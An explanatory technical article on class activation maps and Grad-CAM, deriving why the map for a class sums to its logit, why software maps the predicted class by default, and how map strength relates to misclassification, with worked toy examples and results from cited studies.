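# Why class activation maps follow the predicted class, and what they can explain

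## How a class activation map is computed

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image raised a neural network's score for one chosen class. When a network classifies a photograph of a cat as a dog, the usual map shows the evidence for "dog" because it is computed for the predicted class. This may surprise anyone who expects an explanation to expose the mistake.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced class activation mapping in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They wanted a network trained only to name what an image contains to also show where it is, without needing boxes drawn around objects in the training images. Researchers then used the maps to explain predictions in medical imaging and other fields, and developed many variants. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers that produce, refine or analyse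 such maps in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*.

### From an image to a score

Zhou and colleagues designed the method for convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a small window of learned numbers, called a filter, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, with large values where the filter's pattern is present. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges. Later layers take earlier feature maps as input, so their filters can respond to larger and more specific patterns. In one of Zhou and colleagues' networks, the channels that mattered for the class "Lakeland terrier" included some that responded to dog faces and body fur.

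Only global average pooling and a linear layer follow the last convolutional layer. Pooling reduces each channel to its mean over all grid positions, which measures how strongly the channel's pattern is present in the image as a whole but discards where it is. The linear layer has one weight for every pair of channel and class, which is positive if the channel is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against it. The class's raw score, or logit, is the sum of the pooled values, each multiplied by its weight for that class.

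Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit, and therefore the highest probability. The true label, by contrast, is the class that people assigned to the image. The true labels are used during training to adjust the weights, but the trained network receives only the pixels when it classifies an image.

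### The map and the logit

Write f_k(x, y) for the value of channel k at grid position (x, y), and w_k^c for the weight that connects channel k to class c. Σ_k means adding up over all channels, and Σ_xy adding up over all grid positions. Zhou and colleagues define the class activation map for class c as

M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x, y)

At each position, that is, the map adds up the channels, each multiplied by its weight for the class. The logit uses the same ingredients in a different order. The network first pools each channel, F_k = Σ_xy f_k(x, y), and then applies the weights:

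S_c = Σ_k w_k^c F_k = Σ_k w_k^c Σ_xy f_k(x, y)

The weight w_k^c does not depend on position, so it can move inside the inner sum. The order of two finite sums makes no difference to the result, so they can change places:

S_c = Σ_xy Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x, y) = Σ_xy M_c(x, y)

The sum of all values in the map, the map total, is therefore the logit.

A made-up network with two channels and four grid positions gives a numerical example. One channel responds to floppy ears and the other to whiskers. Their weights for "dog" are 2 and −1, and their weights for "cat" are −1 and 3. The input image shows a cat with folded ears.

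| Position | Floppy-ear channel | Whisker channel | Map for "dog" | Map for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | −4 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 6 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Sum | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

Pooling first gives 2 × 5 − 1 × 3 = 7 for "dog", the same as the total of the dog map. The model predicts "dog" with a softmax probability of about 95%. The dog map peaks at the top left, on the folded ear. The whiskers at the top right are good evidence for "cat", but a map shows them as such only if someone picks "cat" as the target class, the class whose weights are used to compute the map.

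*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) describes the same fact in terms of layers. Swapping the pooling and linear layers does not change the output, so the network can also be thought of as scoring every grid position for every class and then pooling the scores. The map for "dog" is the grid of dog scores just before the pooling. The raw map, before software removes its negative values and rescales it for display, is therefore the logit itself divided up by position, not an estimate of what mattered to the last layer. This is rather unusual among explanations.

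The identity needs two small adjustments for most networks. Zhou and colleagues describe their pooling as an average but write it as a sum. If the network averages, the logit is the map total divided by the number of grid positions. In the example, the logits become 1.75 and 1. The ranking of the classes and the pattern of each map don't change, but the probability of "dog" falls to about 68% unless the weights grow to compensate, as they can in training.

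The other adjustment concerns the bias, a constant that the last layer adds to a class's logit regardless of the image. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had little or no effect on classification. *CNN Attention Guidance for Improved Orthopedics Radiographic Fracture Classification* (2022) gives the formula for a network with average pooling and a bias, in which the logit is the average of the map over all positions plus the bias. A bias has no position, so no map can display it. With the original sum pooling, a bias of 4 for "cat" in the example would raise its logit to 8 and make "cat" the predicted class. Both maps would stay the same, and the dog map would still have the larger total.

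### What the method asked of the network

The derivation works only if just pooling and one linear layer come between the last feature maps and the logits. Several networks popular in 2015, including AlexNet and VGGnet, instead ended with several fully connected layers. Every output of such a layer depends on every input, so these layers mix the positions together in ways that no single set of weights can undo.

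Zhou and colleagues therefore rebuilt the networks. They cut off the final layers and added one convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, followed by global average pooling and a single linear layer with softmax. They then continued training on the 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes of ImageNet's classification benchmark. GoogLeNet already used average pooling, but its last grid was only 7 by 7. They also removed some of its later convolutional layers to get a 14 by 14 grid, because the network located objects better with a finer grid.

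The rebuilding reduced accuracy somewhat. In the table, top-1 error is the percentage of validation images whose true label was not the highest-scoring class, and top-5 error is the percentage whose true label was not among the five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Top-1 error, original | Top-1 error, rebuilt | Top-5 error, original | Top-5 error, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGnet | 31.2 | 33.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
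| GoogLeNet | 31.9 | 35.0 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| AlexNet | 42.6 | 51.1 | 19.5 | 26.3 |
| AlexNet, two more convolutional layers | 42.6 | 44.9 | 19.5 | 20.9 |

Zhou and colleagues summarise this as a drop of 1 to 2 points in most cases, which fits the top-5 figures. On the stricter top-1 measure, the drop was 2.2 points for VGGnet, 3.1 for GoogLeNet and 8.5 for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet recovered most of its drop.

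Some later networks can produce a class activation map without being modified or retrained. ResNet and DenseNet, two widely used families, already end in average pooling and one linear layer, as Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*.

### Grad-CAM

For everything else there is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, kept the idea of a weighted sum of feature maps but found the weights in another way. Their method takes the gradient of the target class's logit with respect to each value in the feature maps: how fast the logit would change if that one value rose slightly and everything else stayed put. Averaging these gradients over the Z positions of channel k gives the channel's weight,

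α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_xy ∂S_c / ∂f_k(x, y)

and the map is Σ_k α_k^c f_k(x, y), with negative values set to zero. Any network will do, provided that one can compute the gradient. The whole procedure takes one pass forward through the network and a partial pass back. On VGG-16 the boxes that Selvaraju and colleagues derived from Grad-CAM maps were about as accurate as those from CAM, with a top-1 localization error of 56.51% against 57.20%, and the network kept its original classification accuracy.

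When average pooling and one linear layer follow the feature maps, the two methods give the same map up to a constant. Draelos and Carin show this most cleanly. In such a network the logit is

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c (1/Z) Σ_xy f_k(x, y)

Raising a single value of channel k by one unit, at any position, changes the logit by w_k^c / Z. The gradient is therefore the same at all Z positions, and its average is α_k^c = w_k^c / Z. Before negative values are removed, the Grad-CAM map is then M_c(x, y) / Z. On a 14-by-14 grid, each value is 1/196 of the corresponding value in the class activation map. Rescaling for display cancels this factor, so the two pictures are identical. Adding a bias to the logit doesn't change this result, because the gradient of a constant is zero.

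This agreement does not hold for other architectures. If a linear layer follows the feature maps directly, with no pooling in between, it has a separate weight for every position in every channel, and Grad-CAM averages these into one number per channel. The map then no longer adds up to the logit, and it can highlight positions that did nothing to raise the logit. With several fully connected layers, as in VGG-16, the gradients also vary from image to image. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore describe Grad-CAM's weights as a partial linearization, a straight-line approximation of the later layers.

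Eshghi and colleagues note that most members of the family keep the weighted sum and differ in how they choose the weights, which layer they take the feature maps from, and how they evaluate the result. Score-CAM, for instance, masks the image with each feature map and uses the network's resulting score for the class as that map's weight. Ablation-CAM removes a channel and measures how far the score falls.

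### Faithfulness, and two things it is not

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper is about language models, but its definition also applies to image models. An unfaithful explanation that looks convincing may be the worst case, since a user has no reason to doubt it.

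In the architecture of Zhou and colleagues, the logit can be calculated exactly from the final feature maps, and the raw map is faithful to that last step by construction. Faithfulness to the rest of the network is harder to establish. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the evaluation of faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers have to use proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree. One proxy is occlusion, which means masking a patch of the image, running the network again and measuring how much the score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues compared occlusion results with heatmaps on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM (1 would mean that the map and the occlusion test ranked the patches identically). CAM's correlation can be low even though its raw map accounts exactly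 for the logit, because masking sends an altered image through every layer, while the map is exact only for the last step.

It helps to separate three questions, because each needs different evidence. Whether the prediction is right depends on the true label, regardless of the map. Whether the map shows what produced the prediction depends on the network's calculation, not on the label. Checking whether the map covers the object requires a box or outline that a person drew, but no knowledge of how the network works.

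The answers often differ. Draelos and Carin give the example of a network that recognises trains by their tracks. The prediction is right, and a faithful map highlights the tracks but not the train. Someone who graded that map by its overlap with the train would fail it, blaming the map for the network's reliance on the tracks. They conclude that overlap with the object should never be used to test whether an explanation is correct.

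Zhou and colleagues' rebuilt GoogLeNet ranked the true label first for 65.0% of the validation images, but met the localization standard, which requires both the right class and a well-placed box, for only 43.6%. So for about a third of the images it classified correctly, the box missed the object or fitted it badly. Some of these failures may come from the rule for drawing the box rather than from the map. The rule draws the box around the largest region above 20% of the map's maximum.

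Some evidence also suggests that accuracy and faithfulness need not rise together. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to 90 image classifiers of three architectures. One of its measures of faithfulness, Faithfulness Correlation, showed no consistent trend with accuracy in any of the three. This result concerns whole models, not single images, and relies on one proxy for faithfulness. Still, it fits Jacovi and Goldberg's principle that an interpretation method should work for incorrect predictions just as it does for correct ones, and that a test of its faithfulness should not use human-supplied labels.

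## Why the map follows the predicted class

In the formula M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x, y), the network computes the feature maps f_k from the image's pixels. Training fixed the weights w_k^c beforehand, so they are the same for every image. A person or a program picks the class index c. The formula has no term for the true label. If two annotators disagree about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, the network still produces the same feature maps and logits, and the map for each class stays the same.

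The same is true of Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, which find the weights in other ways. Both need a class index, but it doesn't have to be the correct one.

### Two images with the same prediction

A made-up network, simpler than the one with ears and whiskers, has sum pooling, no bias, a 2-by-2 grid and two channels. Its weights for "dog" are 2 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2, and its weights for "cat" are 0 and 2. The dog map is therefore channel 1 doubled, and the cat map is channel 2 doubled.

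Image A shows a dog. Channel 1 has the value 3 at the top left and 1 at the top right, and channel 2 has the value 1 at the bottom left. Image B shows a cat. Channel 1 has the value 1.5 at the top left, and channel 2 has the value 1 at the bottom right. All other values are zero.

| Position | Image A, dog map | Image A, cat map | Image B, dog map | Image B, cat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
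| Top right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum (logit) | 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The network predicts "dog" for both images, with a probability of 99.8% for A and 73% for B. The prediction for B is wrong. A program that maps the predicted class produces a dog map for each image, and both maps peak at the top left. B's dog map has smaller values than A's, but nothing in it shows that the prediction is wrong. The evidence for "cat" appears only in the cat map, at the bottom right.

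Labels do their work before any of this. During training, the label of each image decides which weights go up and which go down. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labelled class, and with it one training step on one image changes each weight of the last layer by

Δw_k^c = η (t_c − P_c) F_k

Here η is the step size, P_c is the softmax probability of class c, F_k is the pooled value of channel k, and t_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class.

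Suppose image B is a training image labelled "cat" and η is 0.1. The pooled values are 1.5 and 1, and the probability of "dog" is 0.731. The step moves the cat weights from (0, 2) to about (0.11, 2.07) and the dog weights from (2, 0) to about (1.89, −0.07). If the rest of the network stays the same, the logits become 2.76 for "dog" and 2.24 for "cat", so the lead of "dog" shrinks from 1 to 0.52. Both maps also change a little. If an annotator had mistakenly labelled B "dog", the weights would have moved in the opposite direction.

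So the maps depend on labels only through the weights, which were learned from the labels of the whole training set. Once training ends, an image's own label has no further effect on its map, even if the image was in the training set.

### Which class the software picks

Most software chooses the class c if the user doesn't. According to pytorch-grad-cam's *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the documentation of a widely used Python library, leaving the target empty selects the highest-scoring category for each image in the batch. A batch of a hundred photographs may therefore produce maps for dozens of classes, which are hard to interpret without the class names beside them. MONAI's *Visualizations*, the documentation of a medical imaging library, gives the same default for CAM and Grad-CAM, as does ELI5's *Keras*, which covers a tool for explaining image classifiers.

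MATLAB's Grad-CAM function has no default class. According to MathWorks' *gradCAM*, the user must pass a class index or label, and can pass several to get one map for each. The classification examples there first run the network and then pass the label it predicted, so a user who copies them still gets a map for the predicted class. The example code in TorchCAM, another Python library, passes a class number explicitly.

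Users can override all of these defaults. In the current release of pytorch-grad-cam, the target can be a class or any other function that reduces the network's output to a single number, according to grad-cam's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*. ELI5 returns a heatmap for the class the user requested, but its documentation describes the accompanying score as the output for the predicted class. Users who request a different class therefore need to check which class the score is for.

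The default leaves out more when other classes score close to the predicted one. *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), a Keras example, runs a network on a photograph of a cat and a dog together. The two highest logits were 4.61 for "chow", a breed of dog, and 4.38 for "Egyptian cat", so softmax makes "chow" only about 1.26 times as probable as "Egyptian cat". The default would have returned only the chow map, which doesn't show that a cat came a close second. The example requests the two maps separately, by class number.

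Changing the class c can move the highlighted region a long way, even though the image and the network stay the same. Zhou and colleagues mapped the five highest-scoring classes for a picture with the true label "dome". The map for "dome" covered the round upper part of the building, and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network that answers questions about pictures what colour a fire hydrant was. The hydrant had a red base and a yellow cap. The Grad-CAM map for the answer "red" covered the base, the map for "yellow" covered the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

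### Comparing totals only repeats the prediction

With several maps of one image at hand, it is tempting to ask which is the largest. If "largest" refers to the map total, the answer is known in advance. Let T_c be the total of the raw map for class c and b_c the bias of that class. With sum pooling, the logit is S_c = T_c + b_c. The predicted class p has the highest logit, so for every other class c

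T_p + b_p ≥ T_c + b_c

and therefore

T_p − T_c ≥ b_c − b_p

If the biases are equal, the right-hand side is zero, so the predicted class has the largest map total, possibly tied with another class. With average pooling over Z positions, the logit is T_c / Z + b_c and the right-hand side becomes Z(b_c − b_p), which is also zero when the biases are equal.

If the biases are equal, then, the map for the true label of a misclassified image can't have a larger total than the map for the predicted class. On image B, the totals are 2 for the true label and 3 for the predicted class. Comparing totals therefore can't reveal the mistake, because it gives the same answer as the network. If the biases are unequal, the true label's total can be larger, but by no more than the difference between the biases.

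The same is not true of the map's peak, or of its total after software removes the negative values. For a counterexample, we can change the small network's cat weights to (−1, 2), so that channel 1 now counts against "cat". In a new image C, channel 1 has the value 1 at all four positions, and channel 2 has the value 5 at the top left and zero elsewhere.

| Position | Dog map | Cat map | Cat map without negative values |
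|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Top right | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Peak | 2 | 9 | 9 |

The network predicts "dog", with a score of 8 against 6 for "cat". The evidence for "dog" is weak but spread over the whole image, while the evidence for "cat" is strong in one place, so the cat map has by far the higher peak. Without its negative values, the cat map would also have the larger total, 9 to 8. Its three values of −1 therefore decide the prediction, but the picture no longer shows them.

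This matters in practice because most published maps leave out negative values. Grad-CAM sets them to zero by definition, and TorchCAM includes the same step in its formula for the original class activation map. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative values are likely to belong to other classes in the image. When they kept these values, the top-1 localization error on ImageNet's validation images rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Removing the negative values helps to find the object, but the map total then no longer corresponds to the logit.

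### What the predicted-class map reveals about a mistake

When the network misclassifies an image, the predicted class still seems to be the right default for most purposes. A person looking at an error usually wants to know why the network gave that answer, and the map for the predicted class shows where the evidence for it appears. The map for the true class shows what evidence the network had for the correct answer.

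Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) give two examples in *Poly-CAM*. Their method sharpens the coarse map from the last convolutional layer by combining it with finer maps from earlier layers. They applied it to images that VGG16 had misclassified, and used the map for the predicted class as a mask, so that only the highlighted parts of each image remained visible. In one image the network had predicted "strawberry", and the visible part does look like a strawberry. In another it had mistaken a compass for a chainsaw, and the mask brought out features typical of a chainsaw. A map for "compass" could not have brought out those features, because it would show the evidence for a class the network did not predict.

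When choosing these examples, Englebert and colleagues left out confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of retriever, and cases where the predicted object was also in the picture. That makes the examples hard and therefore interesting, but two selected images can't show how often a mask makes an error understandable. A viewer who has just read the word "strawberry" may also find one more easily.

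The cases they left out can be informative too. In MathWorks' *Investigate Network Predictions Using Class Activation Mapping*, a network classifies an image of a coffee cup as a buckle, and the map highlights the strap of a wristwatch also in the picture. The map suggests that this error differs from the strawberry one because the network responded to another object, and "buckle" is a reasonable name for part of a watch strap. The documentation recommends comparing the maps for the true and predicted classes when a network makes a mistake.

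Selvaraju and colleagues made that comparison in their analysis of VGG-16's failures. They collected ImageNet images that the network had misclassified and visualized the predicted and true classes for each, using Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a finer map of individual pixels. Some errors occurred because more than one ImageNet label could fit the picture. They concluded that predictions which look unreasonable can have reasonable explanations. In two of their four published examples, the true class was not among the network's top five predictions. They don't report how many failures became clear in this way, so their analysis doesn't establish how often such explanations can be found.

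Such maps can give reason to doubt the label as well as the network, as a medical study shows. In *Automated artifact detection in abbreviated dynamic contrast-enhanced (DCE) MRI-derived maximum intensity projections*, Kapsner, Ohlmeyer and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect artifacts in breast MRI images. Artifacts are flaws from the scanning process, such as blurring when the patient moves. A radiologist had labelled an image positive if it contained an artifact that could hide a suspicious finding. The better of their two ensembles (groups of networks whose predicted probabilities they averaged) classified 85.8% of 876 test images correctly. It flagged about 86 of the 495 images without a labelled artifact (a specificity of 0.826).

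Kapsner and colleagues then applied Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, to the best single network from that ensemble. They mapped the predicted class for both correct and incorrect predictions. They used MONAI 0.4.0, in which the class activation map already defaulted to the class with the highest logit. Their published examples show the following patterns.

| Prediction | Radiologist's label | Class mapped | Where the maps tended to fall |
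|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Artifact | Artifact | On the artifacts |
| No artifact | No artifact | No artifact | On blood vessels with sharp outlines |
| Artifact | No artifact | Artifact | On regions that looked blurred or very bright |
| No artifact | Artifact | No artifact | On bright spots, dense tissue or sharply outlined vessels |

In four of the published false alarms, the highlighted areas really were slightly blurred. These images were labeled "no artifact" because the radiologist had seen no artifact serious enough to hide a finding. The network seems to have a lower threshold for blur than the radiologist. Maps for the true label would have shown the evidence for "no artifact", which on correctly classified images was sharp vessels, and the blur might have gone unnoticed.

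The evidence has other weaknesses. The same radiologist assigned the labels and interpreted the maps, and the patterns are based on a handful of images per group. Kapsner and colleagues write only that the maps "seem" to correlate with these regions.

Predicted-class maps can also point to a fault in the training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on validation images from the same search engine but scored only 82% on a test set. It had classified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors, and the maps for these errors highlighted the face and hairstyle. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same.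 The retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set, and the maps for the images it had previously misclassified now highlighted the white coat and the stethoscope. The original maps helped the researchers decide where to look, but a heatmap on a face does not show what about the face mattered. The image counts and the retraining were also needed to establish that the network relied on gender.

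### An aeroplane that was not there

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM on classes the network had not predicted. They used an adversarial image, which has changes too small for a person to notice that make a network misclassify it. They altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, and that of "tiger cat" to less than 10⁻¹⁶. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the right animals, which the researchers take as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

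The maps are robust in the sense that they can still locate the animals, but they did so because someone who knew the animals were there asked for those two classes. Default software would have mapped "airliner", and the published figure has no map for that class. The airliner map is the one that matters for explaining the network's answer. The boxer map is well placed even though the network assigned "boxer" a very low probability, so a well-placed map for a class doesn't show that the network assigned that class any considerable probability.

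The attack also changed the scores for the two animals, but the maps still located both. Before the attack, "boxer" was more probable than "tiger cat". Afterwards, "tiger cat" was about 5,900 times as probable as "boxer". The ratio of two softmax probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits, so that difference must have changed by more than 8.6, and at least one of the two logits must have changed by more than 4.

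### When the true label is the target

Localization researchers have reason to map the true class, because they use the maps mainly to find objects rather than to explain predictions. In weakly supervised segmentation, for instance, they train a network to outline objects using images that have labels but no outlines. If a training image is labeled "bicycle", they already know it contains one and need to find roughly where it is. If they mapped the predicted class on a misclassified image, they would give the outline the wrong label.

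ImageNet's localization standard starts from the predicted class and requires both the right class and a well-placed box, so a misclassified image counts as a failure however well its map covers the object. Zhou and colleagues reported a top-1 localization error of 56.40 points for their rebuilt GoogLeNet. Misclassified images account for 35.0 of those points (62%), and the remaining 21.4 come from badly placed boxes on correctly classified images.

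These figures date from 2015 and are now interesting for the scoring rule. Assuming the same predictions produced both scores, subtracting the classification error in the same way for other networks changes how the early results compare. The last column is the percentage of correctly classified images on which the box failed.

| Network and method | Classification error, % | Localization error, % | Box failed although the class was right, % of all images | Box failed, % of correctly classified images |
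|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt GoogLeNet, CAM | 35.0 | 56.40 | 21.4 | 32.9 |
| Rebuilt VGGnet, CAM | 33.4 | 57.20 | 23.8 | 35.7 |
| Original VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 30.38 | 56.51 | 26.1 | 37.5 |
| Original GoogLeNet, CAM | 31.9 | 60.09 | 28.2 | 41.4 |

Grad-CAM on the original VGG-16 has a slightly lower localization error than CAM on the rebuilt VGGnet, but only because the original network classifies images more accurately. Among the images that each network classified correctly, the CAM boxes failed less often. This comparison is also imperfect, because the two networks got different images right, and Selvaraju and colleagues drew their boxes around regions above 15% of the maximum instead of the 20% used for CAM. Still, localization error combines classification and box errors, so it can't show by itself that one method places its maps better than the other.

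The other way is to supply the true label, so that the score doesn't depend on whether the network would have predicted it. In the Pointing Game, which Selvaraju and colleagues adopted from earlier work, the evaluator requests the map for an object known to be in the image and finds the map's highest point. The point is a hit if it lies on an object of that class and a miss otherwise.

The drawback of supplying the label is that the test covers only classes present in the image, so a method isn't penalized if it would highlight a zebra when asked for a bird that isn't there. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore mapped the network's five highest-scoring classes and allowed each method to reject a class if its map's peak stayed below a threshold. Correctly rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. Under these rules, Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for c-MWP, an earlier method for highlighting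 the regions behind a class score.

Outside a benchmark, there is often no true label to supply. A radiologist with a new scan can't request the map for the correct diagnosis, because the diagnosis isn't known yet, but can request a map for each plausible one. Where a label does exist, as in a published figure of misclassified images, the caption needs to name the mapped class. For image B, the heatmap lies at the top left if that class is "dog" and at the bottom right if it is "cat". A reader who mistakes the "cat" map for an explanation of the prediction will conclude that the network based its "dog" prediction on the cat.

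## When the map is weaker on misclassified images

The map for a wrong prediction often has smaller values than the map for a right one. In the small network from the previous section, the dog map totals 8 on image A, which shows a dog, and 3 on image B, which shows a cat misclassified as a dog. A faint map may therefore be a sign of an error, depending on which maps are compared. The phrase "weaker on misclassified images" can refer to three different comparisons.

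### Three comparisons

The comparison may be between the maps for two classes on one image. In that case, the algebra in the previous section shows that if the biases are equal, the true label's map can't have the larger total on a misclassified image.

A reader may also follow one class across many images, some of which contain it, and compare how strong the maps are. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet to detect 14 findings on chest radiographs, such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, and the bias and the grid are the same for every radiograph. Ranking radiographs by total pneumothorax map value therefore gives the same order as ranking them by pneumothorax logit.

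The usual measure of such a ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen radiograph with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The DenseNet's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, was 0.847 at the hospital whose images it was trained on. The radiograph with the finding should therefore have the larger map total in about 85 of 100 such pairs and the smaller one in the other 15. These counts are approximate because the researchers averaged each probability over the radiograph and its mirror image. *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) shows a case of the reversed order, in which a cat had a stronger dog map than a correctly classified dog.

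Most people who call a map weak are probably comparing two images, each with the map for its own predicted class, where one of the predictions is wrong. No identity determines which map is stronger, so the map for the wrong prediction can only tend to be weaker. The figure of 0.847 overstates this tendency, because a reader who doubts a prediction is looking at an image on which the score was already high enough to win. Chapagai and colleagues also considered only the findings that the DenseNet reported, and measured how well the distance above the decision threshold separated true reports from false ones. The AUROC was 0.646, compared with 0.607 on radiographs from a hospital in California and 0.685 on radiographs from two hospitals in Hanoi. Some of the drop from 0.847 may come from pooling twelve findings with different error rates, and the labels at the training hospital came from written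 reports and contain mistakes. But a drop is expected, since the threshold has already removed the low scores.

### Weak evidence and conflicting evidence

With sum pooling and no bias, the values in the predicted-class map add up to the highest logit. The map's tendency to be weaker on misclassified images therefore means that the highest logit tends to be lower when the network is wrong.

One reason is weak evidence. If an animal is blurred, half hidden or in an odd pose, no channel responds strongly and all the logits stay low. The top class then usually leads by only a small margin, so a little stray evidence can put the wrong class ahead, as happened with Image B.

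But an image can also contain strong evidence for two classes. In another cat image given to the same network, channel 1 is 5 in the top left, channel 2 is 4.5 in the bottom right, and all other values are zero. From here on, "image C" refers to this image, not the earlier one, which needed a network with different weights. Its dog logit is 2 × 5 = 10 and its cat logit is 2 × 4.5 = 9.

| Image | What it shows | Dog map total | Cat map total | Lead of "dog" | Probability of "dog" |
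|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dog | 8 | 2 | 6 | 99.8% |
| B | Cat | 3 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| C | Cat | 10 | 9 | 1 | 73% |

The network wrongly predicts "dog" for image C, yet C's dog map has a higher total than A's (10 against 8) and a higher peak (10 against 6). Someone who distrusted faint maps would catch the error on B but trust C more than A, which the network classified correctly.

The softmax probability is the same for B and C, because with two classes it depends only on the winning logit's lead over the other: p = 1 / (1 + e^−lead). Weak evidence tends to lower both the winning logit and the probability, while conflicting evidence lowers only the probability. A single map shows only the evidence for the predicted class, so its strength can't reveal that the other class scored almost as high.

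The map total also depends on the object's size. Pooling adds up evidence over the whole grid, so a dog that fills the picture can have a larger total than an equally clear dog in the distance. A small dog's map may therefore be faint even when the prediction is correct.

A network with a single output computes the probability of one class as 1 / (1 + e^−logit), so a higher logit always means a higher probability. *A Deep Learning Approach to Classify Sitting and Sleep History* (Tuckwell, Keal and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of network to predict from leg movements whether people in a driving simulator had slept enough, and ranked the raw outputs to find the most confident samples to map. That is reasonable with one output, because evidence against the class lowers the same logit and appears as negative values in the same map. A conflict like the one in image C would therefore be visible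 in a single map. With several classes and softmax, the same procedure can select an image like C as the most confident of the three.

### How well logits and probabilities separate right from wrong

Most research on error detection doesn't involve heatmaps. The standard baseline is the highest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel showed in 2017 separates right from wrong predictions well above chance. Two evaluations from October 2026 compare it with the highest logit. In both, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

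Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested four convolutional networks on four image datasets. For each dataset, they trained a new linear layer and kept the pretrained layers fixed. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested networks trained on ImageNet, including a ResNet-50, on images that differ from the training data. In a ResNet, the highest logit is the map total divided by the number of grid positions, plus the bias, so its AUROC is a good approximation of the map total's AUROC.

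| Test images | Network | AUROC, highest probability | AUROC, highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles) | Average of four | 0.883 | 0.813 |
| STL-10 (larger pictures of similar classes) | Average of four | 0.950 | 0.910 |
| Intel-Scene (landscapes and streets) | Average of four | 0.892 | 0.722 |
| OCTMNIST (retinal scans) | Average of four | 0.778 | 0.773 |
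| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | ResNet-50 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| ObjectNet (everyday objects, photographed under controlled variation) | ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 0.795 |
| ImageNet-A (unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard) | ResNet-50 | 0.554 | 0.540 |

Correct predictions do tend to have higher winning logits than incorrect ones. On CIFAR-10, the correct prediction has the higher winning logit in about 81 of 100 pairs. The probability does better in every row, and much better on Intel-Scene. On ImageNet-A, neither score is much better than chance.

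Kalita and Singh also tested the lead of the highest logit over the second highest. Averaged over their four sets, this lead reached 0.874 and the probability reached 0.876. Both scores take the competing classes into account. The highest logit alone, which ignores them, reached 0.804. Errors like image C would produce this pattern. Another possible cause is that Kalita and Singh trained their linear layers only briefly. They blame the resulting uncalibrated scale of the logits for the poor performance of a related score. For the fully trained ResNet-50, the gap was only about 0.015 on the three sets in the table, and about 0.01 on images with added noise, blur or other corruptions.

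Probabilities can rank predictions well and still be inaccurate. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.923 for the highest probability of a ten-class classifier. On a sample of 1,000 images, that probability averaged 98.1%, but only 92.4% of the predictions were right. The classifier's two most frequent errors are the ones in the running example. It classified 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs.

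### Confident errors

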